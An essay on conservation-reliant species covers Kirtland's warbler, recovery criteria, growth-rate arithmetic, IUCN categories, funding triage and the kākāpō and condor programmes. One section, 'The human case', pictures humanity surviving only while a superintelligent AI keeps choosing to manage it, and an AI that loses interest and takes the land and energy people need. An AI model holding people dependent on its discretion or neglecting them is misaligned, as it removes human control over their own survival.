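# Conservation-reliant species and permanent dependence on a custodian

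## What is a conservation-reliant species?

A conservation-reliant species faces persistent threats and needs continuing management to prevent or slow its decline. Kirtland's warbler, a small North American songbird, is a standard example. It breeds in jack pine forest that fire renews, but people no longer let large wildfires burn there. Brown-headed cowbirds also lay their eggs in warbler nests, at the expense of the warblers' own chicks. Managers therefore burn stands of pine and keep cowbird numbers down, and the warbler would be in danger again if they stopped. The custodian of a species is the person or institution whose continuing action keeps a dependent population alive.

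The concept came out of a friendship between J. Michael Scott, a biologist, and Dale Goble, who taught wildlife law at the University of Idaho. Scott's work on endangered birds in Hawaii and on the California condor had persuaded him that there were no quick fixes for either. As Scott, Van Horne and Wiens recount in *Dale Goble as a Builder of Bridges* (2020), he walked across the campus to the law college to learn how the law worked. Through the collaboration that followed, Scott and Goble found that American law assumed endangered species would eventually recover and stop needing help, but the ecology did not support this assumption.

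### Listing, recovery and release

Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a federal agency (the Fish and Wildlife Service for most species) lists a species as endangered or threatened and writes a plan for dealing with the threats to it. Once the species no longer needs the Act's protection, the agency removes it from the list. This is called delisting, and afterward ordinary wildlife law applies.

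A species can need a great deal of help for a while without being conservation-reliant. People endangered the Aleutian Canada goose by bringing foxes to its nesting islands, and the goose recovered after people removed the foxes. Peregrine falcon numbers crashed when the pesticide DDT thinned the birds' eggshells. Biologists bred falcons in captivity and released them, but, as Rodewald points out in *The Dilemma of Conservation Reliance* (2016), the falcons needed this help only until the threat had abated and their numbers had recovered.

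Scott, Goble and colleagues, in *Recovery of imperiled species under the Endangered Species Act* (2005), suspected that such "walk-away" species are few. Of 1,260 species on the list, the agencies had delisted 13 as recovered in about thirty years and had moved another 22 from endangered to threatened. Money was short and many of the species had declined over decades or centuries, so nobody should have expected most of them to recover by 2005, and the paper does not blame the Act. The larger difficulty was that the most common threats in the United States, degraded habitat and invasive species, often return when people stop managing them. Delisting also removes the protection of the Act, which for most species is the only law aimed specifically at protecting them. If an agency delists a species because its numbers look good while the threats remain, the species is liable to decline towards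 needing listing again.

Scott and colleagues proposed five criteria for recognising a conservation-reliant species:

- People know what the threats are and can treat them.
- The threats are pervasive and keep recurring, as nest parasites and introduced predators do.
- Without continuing management, the threats would put the species at risk of extinction.
- Managers have identified actions that are sufficient to counter the threats, and can carry them out. Prescribed fire, predator control and limits on grazing or public access are examples.
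- Governments, often together with private or tribal bodies, are capable of doing this for as long as necessary.

The paper adds in brackets to the last of these that the phrase "in perpetuity" attracts controversy, which is evidently why the wording is "as long as necessary" instead.

Most of the list describes the custodian, who must know the threat, have a remedy, and be able to keep applying it. A species with an untreatable threat does not meet the criteria, however endangered it is, because it has no remedy to rely on. The golden toad of Costa Rica relied on a reserve for a few years, until a threat arrived that the reserve could not keep out. *Shepherding Nature* (2020), by Scott, Wiens and colleagues, opens with its story. Scientists found the toad in 1964 in one small patch of cloud forest. A reserve protected it, and surveys put its numbers at a steady 1,000 to 2,000. In 1988 observers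 counted fewer than a dozen, and a year later a single male, the last anyone has seen. Drying breeding pools, a shift in the cloud layer or a fungal disease may have killed the toads, but biologists still disagree about the cause.

### The recovery continuum

Scott and colleagues ranked species by how much help they need, rather than dividing them cleanly into recovered and unrecovered. Their ranking, called the recovery continuum, runs from species that need no help to species kept in captivity. The species' positions on it date from 2005.

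The peregrine falcon is at the independent end of the spectrum. It has adapted to built surroundings, nesting on buildings and bridges and eating city pigeons. The American alligator comes next. It maintains viable populations under laws other than the Endangered Species Act and needs no species-specific management. Kirtland's warbler needs periodic intervention in the form of fire. Robbins' cinquefoil, a plant that hikers trampled and collectors dug up, needs continuous action against one limiting factor. The Fish and Wildlife Service delisted it in 2002, but only after drafting an agreement that required a fence and staff on the site. The Hawaiian gallinule is in the same category. *Managing Conservation Reliant Species* (Underwood, Silbernagle and colleagues, 2013) describes it as one of five endangered Hawaiian waterbirds that depend on protected land and actively managed wetlands. Salmon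 are even more dependent because they need continuous restoration of processes across whole river systems.

Species below the salmon receive a different kind of help. In 2005, the California condor lived in the wild only because people kept releasing captive-bred birds. The Guam kingfisher, at the bottom, lived only in captivity.

Scott and colleagues would call a species recovered at several points along this line, but not at the two lowest. They excluded those two partly for a legal reason. Congress wrote the Act to conserve ecosystems as well as the species in them, and a bird can persist through a breeding programme even if its ecosystem is in poor condition. For species higher up, they argued that the decision should depend on how sure one can reasonably be that people will keep up the work. A biologist therefore cannot tell from counts alone whether the warbler is safe, because its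 safety also depends on the agency that lights the fires.

### A test with the growth rate

The idea becomes sharper with a little arithmetic. Let N(t) be the number of animals in a population in year t. The growth rate λ (lambda) is the factor by which that number changes each year:

N(t+1) = λN(t)

If λ stays the same, the population after t years is the starting number times λᵗ. At λ = 1 the population holds steady. At λ = 0.9 it loses a tenth every year, so 1,000 birds become 900 after one year, 810 after two, about 122 after twenty and fewer than 10 after forty-four.

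Under a strict test, a species is conservation-reliant if its population growth rate, λ, is at least 1 with management and below 1 without it. This matches the 2005 paper, where Scott and colleagues require a population under care to "remain stable or increase over time" without help in breeding or moving about.

*Shepherding Nature*, by Scott and colleagues, uses a broader definition. It includes management that only slows a decline, so a species can qualify while its numbers are still falling. In terms of the growth rate, λ must be below 1 without management, and management must raise it, but not necessarily to 1. If managers raise λ from 0.90 to 0.97, the 1,000 birds take about 150 years to fall below ten, instead of 44. The extra century is very valuable if someone uses it to find a better remedy, but otherwise management only delays the same outcome.

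The puaiohi, an endangered Hawaiian thrush, is conservation-reliant under the broader definition, but whether it meets the strict test depends on the kind of help available. *Using population viability analysis to evaluate management activities* compares a modelled baseline without extra management against four kinds of help: rat control, nest boxes, supplementary food and assistance with survival. It models each kind under optimistic and conservative assumptions. In the baseline, the population shrinks. Rat control makes it grow under both sets of assumptions. The other three make it grow only under the optimistic assumptions; under the conservative ones, the birds still decline fairly fast, though more slowly than in the baseline. The puaiohi therefore meets the strict test if rat control is available, but may not if the custodian has only nest boxes.

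*Shepherding Nature* also broadens the term to include species that need continuing management but don't receive it. A species doesn't have to be legally listed either. The New England cottontail and the western pond turtle count, though neither had special legal protection when the book came out. The species must still be imperilled. A deer herd that a state manages for hunters is not conservation-reliant, because it would be in no danger of extinction without the management.

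An average growth rate (λ) above 1 does not guarantee that a population will persist, because growth varies from year to year. A year at 1.4 followed by a year at 0.7 gives an average λ of 1.05, but the population ends the two years at 98% of its starting size. Small populations are at greater risk because one run of bad years can wipe them out. In *The abundance and persistence of Caprinae populations*, a study of wild sheep, goats and their relatives, Harris, Butler and colleagues (2022) note that even a stable or growing population can go extinct if it is too small to absorb these swings. They therefore looked for the minimum number of animals at which the modelled chance of near-extinction drops to 1% or less. A careful version of the strict test would include such a minimum alongside λ.

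λ without care is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same population with and without management in the same years. The estimate has to come from a model, an unmanaged population elsewhere, or a period when care stopped.

### Managing the threat and managing the population

*Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes reliance on threat management from reliance on population management. Threat management is continuing action on what endangers a species, such as predators, parasites or habitat loss. For example, managers in Texas and Oklahoma control cowbirds so that the black-capped vireo can raise its own young, and managers in Hawaii keep down the number of feral goats and pigs in forests. Population management is continuing action on the animals or plants themselves, by moving, breeding or releasing them.

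*Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance*, a study of a North American grouse, links this to an older distinction in conservation biology. The ecologist Graeme Caughley separated research on what drives a population down from research on what endangers a population that is already small. Threat management belongs mainly with the first and assumes that a species will recover once people fix its surroundings. Population management is needed when something about the species itself hinders recovery, such as a way of life too inflexible for its remaining habitat. Often both problems are present and worsen each other, so a custodian ends up doing both kinds of work.

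The growth equation shows why the difference is more than one of technique. Threat management raises λ. Releasing captive-bred animals can leave λ where it was and add a fixed number R each year:

N(t+1) = λN(t) + R

With λ at 0.9 and 20 releases a year, the population settles at 200, because at that size it loses 20 birds a year and the keepers release 20. A count alone would show a stable population, but the wild birds are still failing to replace themselves at the same rate as before, and only the releases (R) keep their number steady.

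In 2005, Scott and colleagues defined a conservation-reliant species as one that can maintain a self-sustaining population in the wild given continuing management. They allowed occasional transfers of animals to keep up genetic diversity, but a population that needs animals added constantly does not sustain itself. They excluded the condor, hatchery-reared salmon, and young salmon that people carry past dams by barge. It is odd that the definition leaves out the most dependent wild populations, but Scott and colleagues wanted the term to identify species that an agency could responsibly delist.

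This narrower usage did not last. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) estimated that 84% of listed species are conservation-reliant, and they counted augmenting a population among the kinds of management that qualify. Goble and colleagues specify that the 84% refers to listed species with recovery plans. Their category of population management then made the condor a regular case of conservation reliance. Later writers mostly follow this wider usage, which is more useful for thinking about dependence itself.

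### The objection from biology

In 2014 Daniel Rohlf, Carlos Carroll and Brett Hartl argued in the journal *BioScience* that the concept had become too broad and needed a definition based on biology. They would reserve it for species that cannot persist in the wild without direct and continuing human manipulation of the individuals or their environment. Carroll, Rohlf and colleagues (2015) restate this definition in *Connectivity Conservation and Endangered Species Recovery* by imagining that humans vanished from the landscape. In that case, the gray wolf would persist and even thrive, but the black-footed ferret, which is threatened by plague, an introduced disease, would have no hope of surviving.

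The objection stems from a worry that a broad enough definition would include every species. Almost any species would be worse off if people were free to destroy its habitat, so if a law against destroying habitat counts as management, almost any species relies on management. Rodewald raises the same problem and gives a similar answer, counting only direct intervention that a species is likely to need indefinitely.

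The narrower definition differs from the 2005 one at both ends of the continuum. It adds the condor, because people manipulate the birds directly and indefinitely. It appears to exclude Robbins' cinquefoil, which Scott and colleagues presented as a model conservation-reliant species, because the threats to the plant were trampling and collecting, and both would end if humans vanished. Kirtland's warbler is hard to classify. Rodewald thinks that the jack pine, and the warbler with it, might sustain themselves if people let wildfires burn over large tracts. People prefer to protect smaller areas and use controlled burns, because letting wildfires burn is expensive and unpopular. She concludes that people have chosen to make the warbler conservation-reliant.

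The meaning of "without management" separates the two camps. It can mean that managers stop work while other people continue farming, building and hunting, or that all people are gone. The wolf's λ may be below 1 in the first case and comfortably above 1 in the second, while the ferret's is below 1 in both.

Goble and colleagues published a response in the same volume of the journal. By 2020, Scott and colleagues, who originated the concept, had conceded part of the dispute. They accept that their early work confused a species' condition with its legal status by tying reliance so closely to the Endangered Species Act. Their example is Kirtland's warbler, which the Fish and Wildlife Service listed as endangered in 1967 and delisted as recovered in 2019. Delisting did not change the bird's needs. It remains conservation-reliant because people still have to control cowbirds and maintain the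 pine.

*Shepherding Nature* does not adopt the test of vanished humans, and it still describes reliance as partly a matter of law and policy, since these affect whether management happens and whether it works. The narrower definition seems clearer here, because whether a species needs care is separate from whether it gets care, as *Shepherding Nature* itself accepts. But few custodians need to know what would happen if humans vanished. An agency deciding whether to cut a budget wants to know what will happen to the species with people still around. The test is more useful for distinguishing species that would no longer need care if people restrained themselves from those that would still need it.

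### Dependence on the Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of the world's threatened species, faced the same confusion earlier. Its 1994 rules included a lower-risk category called "Conservation Dependent" for species that conservation efforts were keeping out of the threatened categories. A species belonged there if stopping the programme devoted to it or its habitat would bring it into a threatened category within five years. This test covers a bird whose nests fail every season without a warden, but it can miss a long-lived tree that no longer produces seedlings, because the old trees may stand for decades after the care ends.

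The IUCN dropped the Conservation Dependent category in 2001, primarily to avoid confounding a species' status with its need for management, according to *Shepherding Nature*. The Red List is meant to measure extinction risk, and a species can be at low risk because people work hard to protect it. Species that would once have been listed as Conservation Dependent now count as Near Threatened. Those that nobody has reassessed since the change still have the old label. A 2024 edition of the list included 125 of them, mostly plants. Australia's national law also has a Conservation Dependent category, which in 2018 contained eight fish species, including the orange roughy and the southern bluefin tuna.

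Dropping the category removed the confusion, but readers of the list could no longer tell a species that was safe by itself from one that was safe because of its wardens. Since 2020, IUCN assessors have been able to show the difference by adding a Green Status to a Red List entry. The Green Status measures how far a species has recovered across its whole range, and it includes a measure of conservation dependence. For this, assessors compare the species' expected score over the next ten years with conservation action to its expected score without it. A large gap means that the species' present condition depends heavily on continued conservation work. The Green Status is optional, so many entries lack it. It measures dependence as a matter of degree and keeps it separate from the risk category. Participants in the American debate had reached roughly the same position by 2020.

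### The human case

In these cases, people are the custodians. The comparison to be tested puts humanity in the warbler's place, surviving only while an AI chooses to manage it. The AI would presumably be a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The human growth rate would be at or above 1 under its care and below 1 without it. As with the wolf, "without it" could mean two things. The AI might disappear and leave behind people who, like the ferret, could no longer survive on their own. Or it might remain, lose interest in people, and go on using the land and energy they need, which would be worse for them than its disappearance. Scott and colleagues wanted reasonable certainty that the intervention would continue before a species was delisted. For humanity, that certainty would depend on whether the AI kept choosing to provide care.

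## How many species need permanent management, and which ones get it?

The usual American figure comes from Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010), who reviewed all the recovery plans that agencies had written for species listed under the Endangered Species Act and classed 84% of the species as conservation-reliant.

Carroll and colleagues list five kinds of continuing action: control of other species, control of pollutants, management of habitat, control of exploitation or human access, and additions to the population. A species counted as reliant if it needed any one of them, so a plant that needs a fence counted the same as a bird that needs captive-bred additions every year. They favour the narrower definition, which would leave out species that need only rules against pollution or overhunting. That would bring the share below 84%.

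The 84% figure covers only listed species with recovery plans, as Goble and colleagues specify. The 2010 abstract applies it to the whole list, and Scott and colleagues do much the same in *Shepherding Nature*. *Species Recovery in the United States* (Evans, Che-Castaldo and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,421 listed species, subspecies and populations, of which 1,173 had an approved plan in January 2010. If the 84% applies to about that many, some 985 species are reliant. They would make up 69% of the whole list if none of the species without plans is reliant, and the total would rise to 87% if all of them are.

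### What a recovery plan can show

A recovery plan records what its writers thought a species needed at the time. Reading every plan is a good way to learn how often biologists expect management to continue, but not whether a species will need it forever. Nobody stopped the management to see what would happen, and the writers could not foresee new remedies or threats.

The plans' treatment of climate change shows how quickly their contents can shift. Scientific American's *Climate change identified as extinction threat* reports a survey by Tony Povilitis and Kierán Suckling, who found climate change named as a threat in 16 of the 87 plans issued from 2001 to 2004 and in 73 of the 123 issued from 2005 to 2008. The species' prospects had hardly changed that much in four years. The results also depend on how researchers classify what a plan says. Evans and colleagues, working from the plans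 approved by January 2010, found climate change listed as a threat in only 26 plans for animals and in none for plants. The two counts cover many of the same plans, so the researchers presumably used different criteria for when a plan lists a threat. The 84% figure depends on similar decisions about what counts as continuing action.

Recovery plans also fail to distinguish between the reasons a threat might be permanent. Sometimes nobody knows a lasting remedy. In large parts of the western United States, an introduced grass called cheatgrass has replaced sagebrush and may cause more frequent fires, which prevent the sagebrush from returning. In other cases, Carroll and colleagues point out, a remedy exists but people decline to pay for it. Engineers could remove or modify the dams that block salmon on the Columbia River, but the economic and legal obstacles are enormous, so the recovery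 plans rely on people moving the fish, both before and after delisting. A plan to transport salmon indefinitely therefore reflects what society is willing to pay for as well as what the salmon need. People also put off dealing with threats that are slow, such as the loss of genetic diversity in an isolated population.

### Counts beyond the American list

The federal list leaves out most of the species in trouble. NatureServe, a nonprofit organisation that ranks American species by extinction risk, tracks more than 28,000 of them, and only about a fifth of those it considers imperilled are on the list. Evans and colleagues estimate that at least ten times as many known species are at risk in the United States as are listed. The unlisted species may need just as much care. *Conservation Reliance Among California's At-Risk Birds* (Wiens and Gardali, 2013) found that birds the state classifies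 only as species of special concern were as conservation-reliant as those listed as endangered or threatened.

The best global estimate came out of negotiations over a United Nations biodiversity agreement, whose draft contained targets for protecting habitat, limiting harvests, controlling invasive species, cutting pollution and slowing climate change. In *Preventing extinctions post-2020 requires recovery actions and transformative change*, Bolam, Ahumada and colleagues (2020) asked how many species would still need help of their own with those targets in place. They took 7,313 species that the IUCN Red List classed as threatened or extinct in the wild, all from animal and plant groups it had assessed completely, and matched each species' recorded threats to the targets.

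In the draft study, 1,977 species had at least one threat that no other target addressed, and 1,521 needed action aimed specifically at them, such as captive breeding, reintroduction, vaccination or extra food. Because 791 species were in both groups, the total was 2,707, or 37% of the threatened species studied. In the journal version, *Over half of threatened species require targeted recovery actions* (2023), the share was 57%, the figure also given in ENN's *Over Half of Threatened Species Require Targeted Recovery Actions*. The median number of such species per country rose from 41 to 54. Since the share changed by twenty points between draft and publication, either figure is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

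Neither the 57% nor the American 84% is the share of species that need permanent care, and the reasons differ. The 57%, from Bolam and colleagues, counts species that need targeted help now, whether or not that help will ever end. One of their cases is a Mexican oak, *Quercus brandegeei*, which no longer regenerates naturally, so people must plant, water and protect the seedlings. Another is the Lord Howe Island stick insect, which has no more than 35 individuals in the wild and thousands in zoos. People plan to return insects to its small island after clearing invasive plants, and if that works, the help might end. The Seychelles warbler went from threatened in 1988 to Near Threatened in 2015 after people moved birds and managed habitat.

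The global method can also miss a species that needs permanent management. A bird that would survive as long as somebody kept trapping rats could fall under the target for invasive species and so might not be included in the 57%, though it would count under the American method. The IUCN's Green Status comes closer to measuring permanent dependence, but its ten-year horizon is too short to establish it.

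### Who pays, and for what

Evans and colleagues combined the agencies' reports to Congress from 1990 to 2010 for 1,292 listed species and found that 52% were declining, 35% were stable and 8% were improving. Most of the rest were presumably extinct.

Annual state and federal spending on listed species rose from $547 million in 1998 to $1.364 billion in 2012, in 2013 dollars. Much of it paid for staff, law enforcement and reviews of building projects. Even if agencies had spent all of it on recovery work, it would have fallen far short of what recovery plans called for. Researchers have estimated that it covered about a third of the need.

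Over those fifteen years, 5% of listed species received more than 80% of the money, while 80% of species shared less than 5%. On average, a species in the first group got more than 250 times as much as one in the second. Most federal money went to fifteen fishes, of which seven were salmon or their relatives and eight were sturgeon. Chinook salmon alone received over $197 million a year.

Differences in cost explain some of this, since restoring a river is more expensive than fencing a hillside, but they don't explain all of it. Among 167 species with individual cost estimates, seven received more than ten times what their recovery plans called for, and eighteen received less than a tenth. The Fish and Wildlife Service has a 36-category ranking system based on degree of threat, potential for recovery, taxonomic uniqueness and conflict with human activities, but seldom uses it, according to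 Evans and colleagues. Congressional representation, the number of staff in a field office and the chance of matching funds from partners have more influence on funding.

The Service has sometimes made its own staff compete for money. Defenders of Wildlife's *Aiming to Succeed* describes a grant programme meant to finish the work on species close to delisting or to a move from endangered to threatened, and to save species on the verge of extinction. The Oregon chub, a small fish, received money in 2009 and was reclassified as threatened a year later. A stable species that needs the same work every year, with no change of status expected, fits neither purpose.

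Some evidence suggests that money helps. *Protecting Endangered Species* reviews several statistical studies of the Act. Miller and colleagues found that species were more likely to be improving if they received a larger share of the money requested in their plans. Kerkvliet and Langpap, who studied 225 species, found that spending made a species less likely to do badly but was unrelated to its chance of doing well. This pattern would fit if much of the money keeps conservation-reliant species stable. But agencies also decide where to spend partly by how a species is doing, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

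### Conservation triage

If there is money for only a third of the work, someone has to decide which third to fund. Conservation triage is the proposal to rank species, or projects for them, by expected benefit relative to cost. The name comes from emergency medicine, where doctors who are short of time first treat the patients they can help most.

A simple version scores each species by the increase in its chance of survival, divided by the cost of achieving it. Take four invented species and a budget of $7 million for the next fifty years:

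| Species | Survival without help | Survival with help | Gain | Cost | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | $1 million | 0.40 |
| Snail | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | $2 million | 0.25 |
| Frog | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | $4 million | 0.15 |
| Bird | 5% | 85% | 0.80 | $7 million | 0.11 |

The bird is in the most danger and would gain the most from help. But the $7 million needed to help it could instead pay for the plant, the snail and the frog together, with a combined gain of 1.50 expected species against 0.80 for the bird. The ranking therefore puts those three first, which leaves the bird with a 5% chance of survival.

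A species that needs permanent management does worse in such a ranking as the planning period gets longer. Suppose rats need to be cleared from the snail's island only once, while the frog needs $80,000 of treatment every year. Over a century, the snail still costs $2 million, but the frog's cost rises to $8 million. If the gains stay the same, the frog's score halves to about 0.08. A custodian who plans for the very long run and ranks species strictly by cost will therefore tend to drop those that need permanent management.

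The gains are also much harder to estimate than the table suggests. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* links reintroduction and translocation with improvement on all three of its measures of status. But people probably reintroduce animals where the prospects already look good. In the same analysis, species threatened by climate change were more likely to have moved to a worse Red List category, but also more likely to have growing populations. Its correlations are therefore a poor guide to what an action would achieve for a particular frog species.

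### For and against

The argument for triage starts from the fact that agencies already choose among species, mostly without saying how. *Conservation Hospice* (2020), an essay critical of triage, reports a finding by Leah Gerber that supports it. She identified 50 species that were still declining even though agencies were spending more on them than their recovery plans recommended. The excess would have fully funded conservation for more than 180 other species. Evans and colleagues add that, without an explicit ranking, the Fish and Wildlife Service cannot tell Congress what additional money would buy, which weakens its case for more funding.

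For conservation-reliant species, Gerber's comparison does not prove that the extra money was wasted, because the care may have slowed their declines. The money also may not be transferable to other species. In an average year, 79% of spending came from federal bodies other than the Fish and Wildlife Service, including the Department of Defense. If one of them spends less on its own species, the savings do not automatically go to species elsewhere.

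*Conservation Hospice* argues that people will demand money for tigers and polar bears until the last one dies, whatever a formula recommends, and that nobody can count on transferring that demand to cheaper species. The essay also objects that triage assumes a fixed budget, although governments could increase it many times over if they wanted to. It adds that ranking by cost works against species that naturally live at low densities, and that desperate cases sometimes produce new methods and public support that help other species. It proposes replacing triage with something like hospice care, in which even a species that will probably die out keeps a claim to some attention. The vaquita, a small porpoise, fell from about 150 animals to fewer than 20 in fifteen years. It would probably get nothing under triage, but under hospice its care would continue in case fishing practices change in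 time.

The objection about fixed budgets is a good reason to ask for more money, but it does not help an agency decide how to spend this year's budget. Even a doubled budget would have covered only about two-thirds of the need. Triage is harder to justify when an agency treats a low rank as permission to stop care altogether, because it cannot reverse that decision once the species is extinct.

The table also treats all species as equally valuable, although no agreed scale of value exists. If people value the bird twice as much as the others, its score rises to 0.23 and it ranks above the frog. Anyone who ranks species has to choose such weights, even if they choose equal ones.

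### Do appealing species get more?

Critics of the Act complain that its money follows charisma, a complaint that bears on humans too if an AI might one day choose whom to look after. Evans and colleagues' breakdown of the 2012 spending offers a rough test. Dividing each group's share by its number of listed species gives an average for each:

| Group | Listed species | Share of spending | Average per species |
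|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 165 | 61.5% | $5.1 million |
| Birds | 98 | 13.3% | $1.9 million |
| Mammals | 101 | 13.0% | $1.8 million |
| Reptiles | 42 | 4.8% | $1.6 million |
| Amphibians | 25 | 1.2% | $650,000 |
| Invertebrates | 238 | 2.9% | $170,000 |
| Plants and lichens | 778 | 3.3% | $58,000 |

The average mammal received about ten times as much as the average invertebrate and thirty times as much as the average plant. This could reflect a preference for large animals, familiar ones or those more closely related to humans, but group averages are too coarse to show which. The law also contributes, because the Act's ban on harming listed species usually does not cover plants on private land, which gives agencies less reason to deal with them.

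Relatedness to humans isn't the whole explanation, since birds did slightly better than mammals and fish did far better than both. Fish such as sturgeon have little popular appeal, but salmon matter to fisheries, and in the Pacific Northwest treaties guarantee several tribes the right to catch them. The species with the most money in the American system get it less because people are fond of them than because people want to keep using them and, in some cases, have a legal right to do so.

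## How does management keep such a species alive?

A custodian can raise a population's growth rate (λ) by keeping more adults alive or by getting more young into the breeding population. A simple version of the sum counts only females and supposes that they can breed at one year old:

λ = adult survival + (daughters fledged per female × their survival to age one)

If 80% of females survive each year, and each female fledges an average of 0.5 daughters, of which 40% reach age one, then the population's annual growth multiplier is λ = 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 1.00, and the population holds steady. Most kinds of management change one or more of these three numbers. Releases add birds from outside the population without changing them.

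### What each intervention changes

Predator control can raise all three. Rats mostly take eggs and chicks, while cats and stoats also kill adults. If rats in the example were destroying half the nests, removing them would double the number of daughters fledged and raise λ from 1.00 to 1.20.

A slow breeder gains much less from safer nests. A female California condor lays one egg at a time, usually every other year, so even if every egg produced a fledgling, she would average only one daughter every four years. Each daughter must survive at least five years before she breeds. For such a species, λ depends mainly on adult survival, and losing one more adult in every hundred lowers it by about 0.01.

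Supplementary feeding mainly supports breeding. Extra food brings females into condition to lay and keeps chicks alive when natural food fails, and it can help adults survive a lean season. It also gives scavengers carcasses that managers know are clean, in place of ones that might contain poison.

Vaccination and veterinary treatment raise survival, but treated animals return to a landscape where the threat remains. These methods also protect only the animals that people catch, whereas clearing rats from an island protects every nest on it, including those nobody has found.

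Managers move animals between sites to counter the genetic effects of isolation. A closed population of N equally breeding adults loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation, which is 5% for ten adults and 0.5% for a hundred. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant, and in birds more eggs fail. A few unrelated immigrants per generation prevent most of this inbreeding and loss of variation. In Illinois, the hatching success of greater prairie chickens recovered after managers brought in birds from other states in the 1990s.

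Managers replace lost animals by breeding others in captivity and releasing them. Bakker, Finkelstein and colleagues estimated in *Practical models to guide the transition of California condors* (2024) that it takes two to three captive-bred juveniles to make up for one lost adult. Newly released birds die at a higher rate during their first two years in the wild, and they take years to start breeding. Putting a captive-laid egg into a failed wild nest raised the population's growth rate about half as much as releasing a juvenile, so managers had largely given up the practice by 2015.

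The best timing of releases depends on the population's growth rate, λ. If the population is growing, releasing all the birds at once works better because their descendants multiply. If it is shrinking, birds released early dwindle along with the rest, so spreading releases over the years works better.

Releases can also speed up a recovery that would continue without them. California's peregrine falcons kept increasing after releases ended, at about 2% a year instead of 9%, according to *Assessing predictions of population viability analysis*.

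### The kākāpō

The kākāpō is a flightless, nocturnal parrot that lives only in New Zealand, can weigh 4 kilograms and can live for up to 80 years. Introduced cats, rats and stoats brought it close to extinction, and conservationists moved all the surviving birds to small islands without these predators (RSE Magazine, *90 poussins en une seule fois, le plus gros perroquet du monde*, 2026). When the current recovery programme began in 1995, there were 51 kākāpō, 20 of them female. The custodians are the Department of Conservation and Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe whose territory covers most of the South Island.

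The islands protect the kākāpō from the threat that nearly destroyed it, but difficulty breeding now limits its recovery. The birds breed only when rimu trees fruit heavily, every two to four years, and their number can only fall in between. Sometimes the rimu fruit never ripens, leaving mothers with little to feed their chicks, so managers put out food.

Feeding kākāpō once worked against the programme because well-fed mothers produced too many sons, and the number of females limits how many eggs the species can lay. Evolutionary biologists explained the bias by the way kākāpō breed. Males compete for mates and do not help at the nest, so a strong son may father many chicks and a weak one none, while most daughters will breed whatever their size. A mother in good condition can therefore expect more grandchildren from sons. Bruce Robertson and colleagues reported in 2006 that managers had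 corrected the bias by rationing food according to each female's weight, so that light females got enough to breed and heavy ones did not get heavier.

Breeding success among male kākāpō was still unequal in the 2026 season. One ten-year-old male fathered ten living chicks, while the two most productive females had four each, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Delight as kākāpō population soars to 325* (2026).

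Every kākāpō wears a transmitter, and staff use its signals to tell when a bird has mated or is sitting on eggs. They can then move eggs to an incubator, shift chicks between nests or raise a sick chick by hand. RNZ's *A clifftop rescue adds to kākāpō chick numbers* (2026) describes a female named Rimu who nested underground at the edge of a 60-metre drop, where rangers could not safely reach her and a chick would probably have fallen on leaving the nest. Two rangers spent days tunnelling in from behind and found a healthy chick. They left the tunnel as a new entrance and blocked the old one.

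The season was the largest on record. Of 83 females old enough to breed, 79 nested. They laid 258 eggs, of which 106 hatched, and 90 chicks reached 150 days, the age at which the Department of Conservation counts them as part of the population. On 1 September the total rose from 235 to 325, according to the Department's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026). The population has grown by about 6% a year on average since 1995.

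Most of the losses came before hatching, as only 41% of the eggs hatched but 85% of the chicks survived. The Department links infertility and poor hatching to low genetic diversity, and all but one of the founders of today's population came from one island, Rakiura. Artificial insemination mixes genes without moving any birds, and it raises fertility by giving a female another chance when her own mating has failed. Ten of the chicks hatched in 2026 were conceived this way, including the first offspring of Ralph, an old male from Rakiura whose genes the population might otherwise have lost.

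The kākāpō programme is now trying to intervene less. At the start of the season, the Department of Conservation announced in *Kākāpō breeding season officially underway* (2026) that staff would leave more eggs to hatch in nests, disturb mothers less and cut back on feeding. They hand-reared only two chicks that season, both of which had needed medical treatment.

A record season with less intervention is encouraging, but it was an easy year to try it. On the two breeding islands in Fiordland, so much rimu fruit ripened that mothers needed no extra food. On the third, Whenua Hou, the fruit failed to ripen and mothers still needed feeding. A season of poor fruit on all three islands would be a better test. Staff could also leave nests alone partly because transmitters showed which ones were in trouble, so they reduced handling without reducing monitoring.

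More birds also need more space. The existing islands are full, and the next breeding season may come in 2028. The programme's science adviser told the Otago Daily Times that the programme will badly need another predator-free site after that season.

### The California condor

The condor's main problem is adult survival. Lead bullets break into fragments inside the animals they hit, and condors swallow the fragments when they feed on the carcasses or on the guts that hunters leave behind. By 1987 no condors remained in the wild, and zoos held the last 27. Releases began in 1992, and at the end of 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them wild, according to Popular Science's *Single California condor mother gets help raising her chick*.

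Field crews try to catch every wild condor once or twice a year, using carcasses as bait. *Tracking solutions to a persistent threat* describes the procedure in Arizona. A condor walks into a large cage, and the crew take a little blood from its leg and test it for lead on the spot with a portable analyser, which tends to underestimate the level. Crews do most of this testing in the autumn hunting season. Green, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of Action to Reduce Exposure of Free-Ranging California Condors*, had found that the rate at which lead built up in a bird depended on its location and the time of year. Badly poisoned birds go to a zoo for chelation, in which a drug binds to the lead so that the body can excrete it.

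#### The 2012 study

By 2012 the number of condors had grown to about 400. In *Lead poisoning and the deceptive recovery of the critically endangered California condor*, Finkelstein, Doak and colleagues (2012) examined whether the species was really recovering. They measured the lead in 1,154 blood samples taken from 150 birds in California between 1997 and 2010, traced its source from the mix of isotopes (forms of lead with different atomic weights), and modeled how the population would do with less management.

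Each year, between 50% and 88% of the condors had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level then considered safe. In 30% of the samples the level was at least 20, enough to suppress most of the activity of an enzyme needed to make haemoglobin. About a fifth of the birds each year reached 45, the point at which vets treat them, and 48% needed treatment at some time during the study. The lead's isotopes mostly matched those of ammunition. Yong (2012), in *Californian condor not extinct yet, but still regularly poisoned by lead*, reports one exception, in which the lead came from paint on a tower where condors roosted.

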